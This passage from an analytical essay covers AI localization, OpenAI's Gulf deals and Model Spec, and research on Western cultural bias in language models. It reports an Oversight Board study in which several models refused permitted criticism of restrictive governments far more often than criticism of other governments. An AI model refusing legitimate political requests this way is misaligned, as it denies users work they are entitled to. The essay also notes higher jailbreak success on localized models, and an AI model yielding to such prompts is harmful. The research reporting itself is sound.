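| No help with persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation | Binding | Binding |
| Localization does not override objectivity | Binding, except for legal compliance | Encouraged but not required |
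| A notice appears when the law has removed information | Binding | A rule that OpenAI can change for a particular version |

So the promise about the balance of facts does not clearly cover the version that Albergotti described. In the Spec, objectivity is a default that a customer can override with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a customer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The model complies, and OpenAI acknowledges that the person asking may not know about the instruction. Honesty is also a default, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) confirms that explicit instructions can override both. It also cites a pledge never to use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise objectivity, but this too covers only OpenAI's own products, such as the public ChatGPT.

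Suppose an Emirati ministry instructs its assistant to describe a regional dispute only from the government's side. If no law requires this, the rule about legal omissions does not apply, and the staff might never see a notice. That seems fairly harmless for a tool that drafts press releases, since press officers everywhere write from their government's side. It would matter much more if schools or the public used the same version. OpenAI's ban on manipulation and on "eroding participation in civic processes" would still apply, but the Spec does not settle whether a consistent political slant would breach it.

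Even in the public ChatGPT, localization may override the Spec's most direct rule against avoiding a subject. This principle, called "No topic is off limits", gives the example of a question about Tiananmen Square, which the model should answer in full. OpenAI gives the principle the lowest level of authority, and the protection against localization covers only the levels above that. The rule on objectivity still limits omissions, so a localized ChatGPT could not simply ignore a massacre.

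OpenAI issued a new Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganization around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The new Spec also adds a default on following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In the Gulf, that default raises the familiar question of whether the norms are those of the population or the government. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

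### Gulf money and access to markets

OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Abu Dhabi. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025 at a $500 billion valuation. A year later, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a new funding round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

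On 2 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a project that turns government regulations into a form AI can read, so that it can help officials check applications. The project already handles food imports, and officials make the final decisions. Mubadala, a state investor, will use OpenAI's models to analyse investments. A five-year agreement with a G42 subsidiary will bring the models to government, businesses and schools. The state oil company ADNOC also announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI and G42, as Stanciuc reported in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* (2026).

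None of this shows that OpenAI made a political concession, and the agreements don't show whether it finished the government version from February. The part about schools matters most because a student who uses the public ChatGPT is covered by OpenAI's promises to consumers, but under the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI only encouraged organizations with their own subscriptions to follow those promises.

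Anthropic faces the same temptation. In a July 2025 memo obtained by Wired, chief executive Dario Amodei told staff the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, even though this would probably enrich dictators. He argued that it is hard to run a company on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He also acknowledged that the prospect of further investment could give such investors soft power over the company. The memo does not show that any investor has changed Claude's answers.

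Apple found another way into a restrictive market. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in February 2025 that Apple had chosen his company's AI for iPhones sold in China. Under an arrangement like this, the Chinese partner takes on the core socialist values requirement, so Apple doesn't have to censor a model of its own, but the answers users get are just as restricted.

### American models and foreign rulers

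A model can also restrict political speech when no government has asked for a special version. This concern prompted the Oversight Board's July 2026 study, in which models on average refused requests to criticize restrictive governments more than twice as often as requests to criticize permissive ones. The restrictive countries were Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, and the permissive countries were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The requests covered both named leaders and institutions, and the Board made each one five times.

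The averages conceal very large differences between models. The Board's text gives separate figures for eight of them.

| Model | Developer | Refusals, permissive countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
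| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |

Commercial interest in the Gulf does not explain this pattern well. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 treated the two groups almost equally, while Google's two models behaved very differently from each other. A company's stated principles do not reliably predict how its models behave either. Google's AI Principles and Anthropic's original 2023 constitution for Claude both refer to human rights, and the constitution also included an instruction to consider how non-Western audiences would see an answer. Yet Claude Sonnet 4 had the widest gap in the table. Both companies tell users to obey local laws, and the Board found it unclear how AI companies handle laws that conflict with human rights.

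Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. It once said that it could not criticize him "or any other specific political leader", but it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro refused four of the five flyers about the crown prince, and Llama 4 Maverick refused one. The Board warns that the reason a model gives for a refusal does not reliably explain what caused it.

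Restrictive laws may not fully explain why models refuse requests. Taiwan strongly protects speech, yet Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive countries. The models may also be reacting to how sensitive a subject seems. Concern for the user's safety may also play a part. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries. The requests came from Australia, though, and this caution might make more sense for someone in Riyadh.

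The Board estimates that the odds of a refusal are 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries, after allowing for differences between models, countries and targets. Because the study covered only ten countries, the plausible range is wide, from about 2.8 to 27. The Board tested the underlying models in March 2026, in English and with the cloud providers' extra filters turned off, so a consumer chatbot might behave differently. The study also can't show what a user inside Saudi Arabia would receive. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that careless development could explain many of the results without deliberate censorship.

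Meta funds the Board through a trust it does not control, and the Board says Meta had no role in the study. The results were unfavorable to Meta, whose Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of requests about restrictive countries and none about permissive ones.

The Board wants AI companies to publish and explain government requests that affect their models, including requests made during training, as some social media companies already do for requests about posts. If OpenAI did this for the UAE, outsiders would no longer have to rely on one unnamed source to learn what the government asked for.

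## Models for other countries, and the evidence of Western bias

Most national AI projects assume that general-purpose models carry Western values because they learned mainly from English text, and that a home-grown model would do better. HUMAIN's complaint that foreign companies serve Arabic speakers poorly is one version of this view. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the English share of the training text for GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 3 at roughly 92–95%. The evidence that models lean Western is fairly strong, though much less precise than many studies suggest, but there is little evidence that national models correct this.

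### How researchers measure a model's values

Researchers usually test a model by asking it questions from the World Values Survey, which polls large samples of people around the world, and measuring how far its answers are from each country's average. The best-known version of this test uses ten questions on subjects such as God, abortion, homosexuality, national pride and respect for authority. A statistical method turns the ten answers into a point on a two-dimensional map. The horizontal axis runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and gender equality. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values.

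*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) placed GPT-4o at 3.66 on the horizontal axis and 0.18 on the vertical axis. If a hypothetical country's population were at 0.66 and −0.82, the model would be 3 units away horizontally and 1 unit vertically, a distance of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2.

Later research on Western bias in AI models builds on two studies from 2023. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues found that models performed on psychological tasks most like people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The further a population was culturally from these societies, the less the models resembled it, with a correlation of −0.70. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's answers with international opinion polls and found that its default answers were closest to those of people in the United States and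 some European and South American countries.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) introduced the map test in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, and the revised paper covers five OpenAI models and 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's, so a distance of 3.2 would put the invented country towards the far end. To reduce these distances, they tried simply telling the model to answer as an average person born and living in a given country. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, and its average distance from all countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

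### Results on newer models

Most later tests have found the same Western bias, even in models from outside the West. Nguyen and Ahmad tested twelve models, and the ten they could place on the map all fell in its self-expression half, including four from China. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with six countries on a standard set of cultural dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. Five of the eight were closest to the United States, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1. DeepSeek's models differed from China's scores by an average of more than 40 points per dimension. A model can therefore follow the Chinese government's line on Tiananmen Square and still give fairly American answers to questions about family and work.

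Some results do not fit the pattern of Western bias. The same test put GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 close to Iran, which is hard to explain by their training text. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, found that PaLM, an older Google model, came closest to Russia and Vietnam on whether people would object to homosexual neighbours. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) used debate statements instead of a questionnaire and concluded that American and Chinese models each reflect the values of the country where they were built.

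A questionnaire may also be a poor guide to the advice a model gives. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, on subjects such as arranged marriage and duty to parents, from users in ten countries. Other models scored the advice from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first). The advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than the survey data for the user's country. The gap was widest for Nigeria, while for Japan the advice was less individualist than the survey data.

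The dilemmas are an improvement on a questionnaire, but the survey data look mislabelled. The paper uses question 75 to measure attitudes to gender and question 45 to measure attitudes to divorce. In the survey's own questionnaire for that round, question 75 is about confidence in universities and question 45 is about respect for authority. The reported gaps, including the Japanese exception, may therefore not measure what the paper says they do.

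Its comparison of languages does not depend on the survey. When users named their country, writing in that country's main language instead of English made Claude's advice slightly less individualist and Gemini's slightly more individualist. Both shifts were about 0.14 points, and GPT-5.4 showed no clear effect. Findings from other studies are also mixed. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that the language used can steer models significantly towards a country's opinions, while the study of debate statements generally found no significant effect. A developer can't assume that translating the interface will also change the model's values.

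### When the wording moves the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, object that many of these results may come from the test instead of the model. They asked five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted answers by more than the standard deviation of average answers across 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. One step on a four-point question is 0.33, so a format change exceeds that standard deviation if it moves just over a third of answers one step in the same direction.

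Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The model favoured some countries when they forced it to choose, but when they added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time.

Nguyen and Ahmad found similar problems in the map test. In 42% of pairings of a model with a question, rewording and random sampling caused more variation than there was between models. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one Mistral model by 2.4 units, so a distance like the invented country's 3.2 could shrink or grow a lot. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer in 25 of 29 rewordings.

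Khan and colleagues do not conclude that such tests are worthless, and *GYROval* (2026) partly answers their objection. It judges stability by whether models keep the same order when the prompts change. If rewording makes every model sound more individualist, their scores change but their ranking may not. But a ranking shows only that one model is more individualist than another, and a ministry that wants to know how well a model fits its population needs to know the distance between them. The general Western lean is more trustworthy than any model's exact scores, since it has appeared in many models and under several methods.

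Another weakness is in the surveys themselves. Yao and colleagues also asked their Asian participants to rank values in concrete situations. A person's questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values they would put first only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants ranked conformity above independence in questions about law and social justice, but ranked independence well above conformity in questions about personal life choices. A model could match South Korea's survey averages exactly and still give advice that few South Koreans would want.

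### Human rights in eight languages

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested models against a universal standard instead of a national average. They used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The scenarios varied in how severe the restriction was and whether there was a state of emergency. They used Google Translate to translate the scenarios into seven more languages, for 1,152 versions in all. Eleven models gave open-ended responses, and GPT-4.1 scored each response from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

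Most models accepted restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, had the largest gap between languages, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. The models' answers also changed with the role they were given. In three of the languages, Samway and colleagues told them to act as a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority. In English, scores for the two roles differed by an average of 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Google's Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 with no instruction but almost 5 as a defender of government authority, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 2.4 in that role. An operator could therefore undo much of the developer's work on human rights in most of these models with one sentence that the user never sees.

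The language results do not show that Chinese or Hindi speakers care less about human rights, because the researchers did not poll them. An American model wrote the scenarios in English, and software translated them. Software then translated the responses back into English, and the same model scored them. The gap could come from the training text, since the Chinese state has heavily shaped what is written in Chinese, or from safety training that works best in English. Chinese speakers also include people in Taiwan and Singapore, who live under very different governments. In the only comparison with people, which used four annotators and 20 scenarios, most of the models endorsed restrictions more often than the annotators did. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's answers as a population's opinion.

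Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, in *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, looked for a trade-off between cultural variety and human rights. BLOOM and Qwen, the models whose survey answers were less WEIRD, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that conflicted with human-rights principles, especially on gender. The difference is small and comes from comparing different developers' models, so it doesn't prove that making a model less Western causes the conflict. Still, a developer who corrects for Western bias should check how the model's answers about women change.

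### Local knowledge

National developers usually promise to reflect local values, but the best tests of their models measure knowledge. Chae and colleagues compared ten models on questions about six countries, mainly from citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. The table gives the results for five of the countries. It includes the smaller Llama 3 because the Thai and Nordic models are based on it.

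| Questions about | Home-grown model | Its score | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen2-72B | 85% | 82% | 46% |
| France | Mistral-123B | 95% | 98% | 82% |
| South Korea | HyperClovaX | 72% | 88% | 38% |
| Thailand | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 46% | 73% | 47% |
| Norway | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61% | 95% | 62% |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o. The Thai and Nordic models are much smaller, which puts them at a disadvantage, but neither did better than the Llama model it was built on. South Korea's HyperClovaX had one success, when native speakers rated its continuation of a Korean novel as a better cultural fit than GPT-4o's. Local training also seems to have weakened some safeguards. Prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules worked on Llama 3 8B about 16% of the time, and two to three times as often on its Thai and Nordic versions.

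Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, better explain what local training can do. They wrote 327 questions about Portugal without naming the country, such as the year of "the republican revolution". Gervásio 70B, a Llama model retrained for Portuguese, answered 40% correctly, against 26% for the original. But when the researchers told both models to assume a Portuguese context, the original scored 63% and Gervásio 61%. Llama could already answer most of the questions, and the retraining mainly taught it to assume that they were about Portugal. This is useful because users in Portugal should not have to specify their country, but an instruction can do the same for less money.

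Singapore's SEA-LION adapts existing models mainly to the languages of Southeast Asia. AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, has built versions on models from Meta and Google and, since November 2025, on Alibaba's Qwen. AI Singapore chooses the regional text, but the result still reflects the original developer's training, which in Qwen's case includes political restrictions. Yao and colleagues asked models, including a Qwen-based SEA-LION, to play members of Asian communities. Both general and regional models matched a community's values less well than a small random sample of its members did. In 2024 the Indonesian companies Indosat and GoTo launched Sahabat-AI, whose first models added more Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese to versions of SEA-LION. Those versions were themselves adapted from an American model.

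India's state-supported projects also begin with language. BharatGen trains on Indian data to represent the country's many languages, and in April 2025 the government chose the Bengaluru company Sarvam to build a national model. The tests described here don't include BharatGen, Sarvam's model or Sahabat-AI, so they cannot show whether the values of any of these differ from a general model's.

In Europe, the case for home-grown models is more about language and independence from American suppliers than about different morals. Mistral, a French company, presents itself as a European champion, but *The American Ghost in the Machine* found that Mistral Large was not close to any of the six countries it studied, including France. Meta's Llama 3.1 was closer to the French. Public projects such as OpenEuroLLM aim to cover all the EU's official languages. Elected legislators have set the legal limits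 on all of these models. The EU's AI Act aims to protect the rights in its Charter of Fundamental Rights, which bans discrimination on grounds that include sexual orientation. Neither text specifies how a chatbot should answer a moral question, but an EU government that wanted a model to disparage gay people would find it much harder to defend that legally than a government outside the EU would.

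### Moral values

*LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026), an academic project on Sri Lankan values, is one of the few to state exactly which values were trained into a model and who picked them. The researchers surveyed 205 people in Sinhala, Tamil and English about 51 candidate values and kept the 40 that more than half endorsed. They then used GPT-5-Mini to turn Sri Lankan news reports into about 150,000 training examples illustrating these values. Qwen models trained on a mix of these examples and general Sinhala material did better on the researchers' own test of Sri Lankan values, in both English and Sinhala, but a model from another family did not reliably improve.

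Unusually, the public rather than a government chose these values. But 205 volunteers are a small sample for a national list, and a majority threshold excludes values that only a minority holds. The mixture also included general Sinhala material, so some of the improvement may come from better Sinhala rather than different values.

Asking local people to rate a model's answers is a more common method, but it may teach the model less about their values than it seems to. Yao and colleagues examined why people said they preferred one answer to another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the reasons mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. A company that hires local raters could get a more helpful model whose values have barely changed.

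### Facts and political speech

Taiwan's concern is mostly factual accuracy. In October 2023 Academia Sinica, its national research academy, withdrew an experimental model whose answers had named Xi Jinping as Taiwan's leader and China's national day as Taiwan's. The researchers had adapted Llama 2 using data that included material from China. Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council released TAIDE in April 2024, partly to address this problem. TAIDE was also based on Llama, but its developers added licensed text in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. Here too a state body chose the material, but this one is answerable to voters. Someone who favours universal standards could support TAIDE, because naming Taiwan's president correctly makes a model more accurate for everyone.

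India's disputes over political speech have involved foreign chatbots. In February 2024 Google's Gemini told a user that some experts had described Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies as fascist, and a minister said the answer broke Indian law. The next month the government told platforms to get its permission before releasing undertested models, then dropped the demand about two weeks later. Sarvam depends on the same government for support, so questions about Modi would be an obvious place to start testing its models, though these disputes don't show that the models protect him.

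Russia's demand is more explicitly about values. In November 2023 President Vladimir Putin told an AI conference in Moscow that some Western models were biased and ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture, and called for Russian alternatives. He revised the national AI strategy by decree in February 2024. Like China, Russia already has an official list of values. A 2022 decree lists "traditional values", including patriotism and a strong family, but it is a general policy and does not set a test that chatbots must pass. The leading Russian models come from Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sber, and none of the value tests described here covers them. A useful test would cover both marriage and the war in Ukraine, because a model's answers could match many Russians' views on marriage but only the government's on the war.
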